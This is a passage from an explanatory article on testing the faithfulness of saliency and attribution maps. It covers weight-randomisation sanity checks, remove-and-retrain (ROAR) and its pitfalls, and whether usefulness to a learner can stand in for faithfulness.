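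None of the methods clearly helped on ImageNet, and GradCAM had the lowest score. Colin and colleagues found that measures of faithfulness did not predict when maps would help. A map's complexity and how hard it was to tell what mattered in the marked region were better predictors of failure. GradCAM can show that a classifier uses the snow in an image, but if it marks a dog's head, a person still has to work out whether the ears, the fur or the shape mattered.

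### Randomising the teacher

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose a simpler check that requires no known answer. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input, and recompute the maps at each stage. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those maps by GradCAM's. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in an image without using a network.

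An edge detector's maps might still raise a student's score, because an outline could direct an image classifier to a bird instead of the sky behind it. The random-map control wouldn't reveal this, since random maps don't outline anything, but a control with maps from an untrained teacher would.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signed maps lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values continued to resemble the originals. Nourbakhsh and colleagues discarded the signs of their gradient-based maps before giving the maps to the translation students. If text models behave like image models here, that step removed some of the information that depended on the teacher's training.

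Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks' integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit's shape, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a properly trained network.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be faithful. A method that marked sentiment words for any trained teacher and produced noise for an untrained one would pass the weight test, but its map would be wrong for the teacher that uses only studio names.

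Failing the check can also be misleading, because the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to identify the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation marked the correct object for each model and passed this version of the check. Researchers still use the original version. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and reports that the classifier's maps change greatly when its weights are random.

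### Removing pixels and retraining

Like the student test, another early test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) trains a second model. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts in the map's favour.

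Retraining avoids the problem deletion tests have with unfamiliar inputs. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photos cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered photos reached 63.5%.

By this measure, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random maps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance.

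ROAR has the same weakness as the student test because the new network learns the true labels. In the studio example, removing the names leaves all the sentiment words, and a new network could still classify every review correctly. Removing the sentiment words leaves the names, which give the right answer only 95% of the time. ROAR would therefore give the unfaithful maps higher scores, because only removing the words they highlight lowers accuracy. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection about two redundant features. If the original model uses only the first, the retrained one can switch to the second, and the correct map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they explain, and that redundancy can hide an effect.

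A newer analysis shows that maps can score better on ROAR while losing information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; workshop version 2026) gives an example with two coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. Suppose a map marks the first toss for one kind of model and the second for another, so it shows which kind of model it explains. ROAR then removes the first toss only some of the time. Replacing all the maps with one that always marks the first toss makes ROAR remove that toss every time, which improves the score. But the map is now the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them.

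ROAR tends to favour blurry maps. On photos of birds, a retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28.2% after one random rectangle of the same total size was removed. Neither choice of pixels depends on a model. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods and controls, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

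One way to check student scores is to change the maps without using the teacher, for example by extending each mark to the whole phrase. Such a change can't add information about the teacher, so if it raises the student's score, the increase must come from something else, such as more information about the task or a format that is easier to learn from.

### Usefulness as a separate aim

If explanations are meant to help a learner, a format that is easier to learn from is a real improvement. Pruthi and colleagues base their idea of an explanation on a theory of human reasoning in which people explain their decisions so that others can anticipate future ones. On this view, the student's gain directly measures how well an explanation serves its purpose, and there is no need to infer faithfulness from it.

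Colin and colleagues also defend usefulness as the goal. A simplified account of a network may be easier to understand than a complete one, but it may mislead people about the network. They expect the most useful explanations to lie between the two, so a method could become more useful by giving up some detail. Hong and Roth likewise treat better prediction as a practical standard, while acknowledging that an explanation can improve prediction without being faithful.

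This defence is sound as long as the test matches the intended use. The sentiment maps in the studio example are useful to a student that only has to imitate the teacher on ordinary reviews. They would mislead a small studio that wants to know why the classifier rejects praise for its films, because the answer lies in the reviews where name and sentiment conflict. Similarly, written reasoning helped Hong and Roth's judge almost as much when it came from another model, so it is a poor basis for choosing between models.

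People who use maps to look for unknown shortcuts need faithfulness most, because they can't select the relevant test inputs in advance. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining the real model, they train similar models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the attribution method marks it. For a medical classifier, this could mean adding watermarks to X-rays with randomly reassigned labels. The tests should cover several kinds of feature, since a method that finds watermarks may still miss a slight change in brightness.
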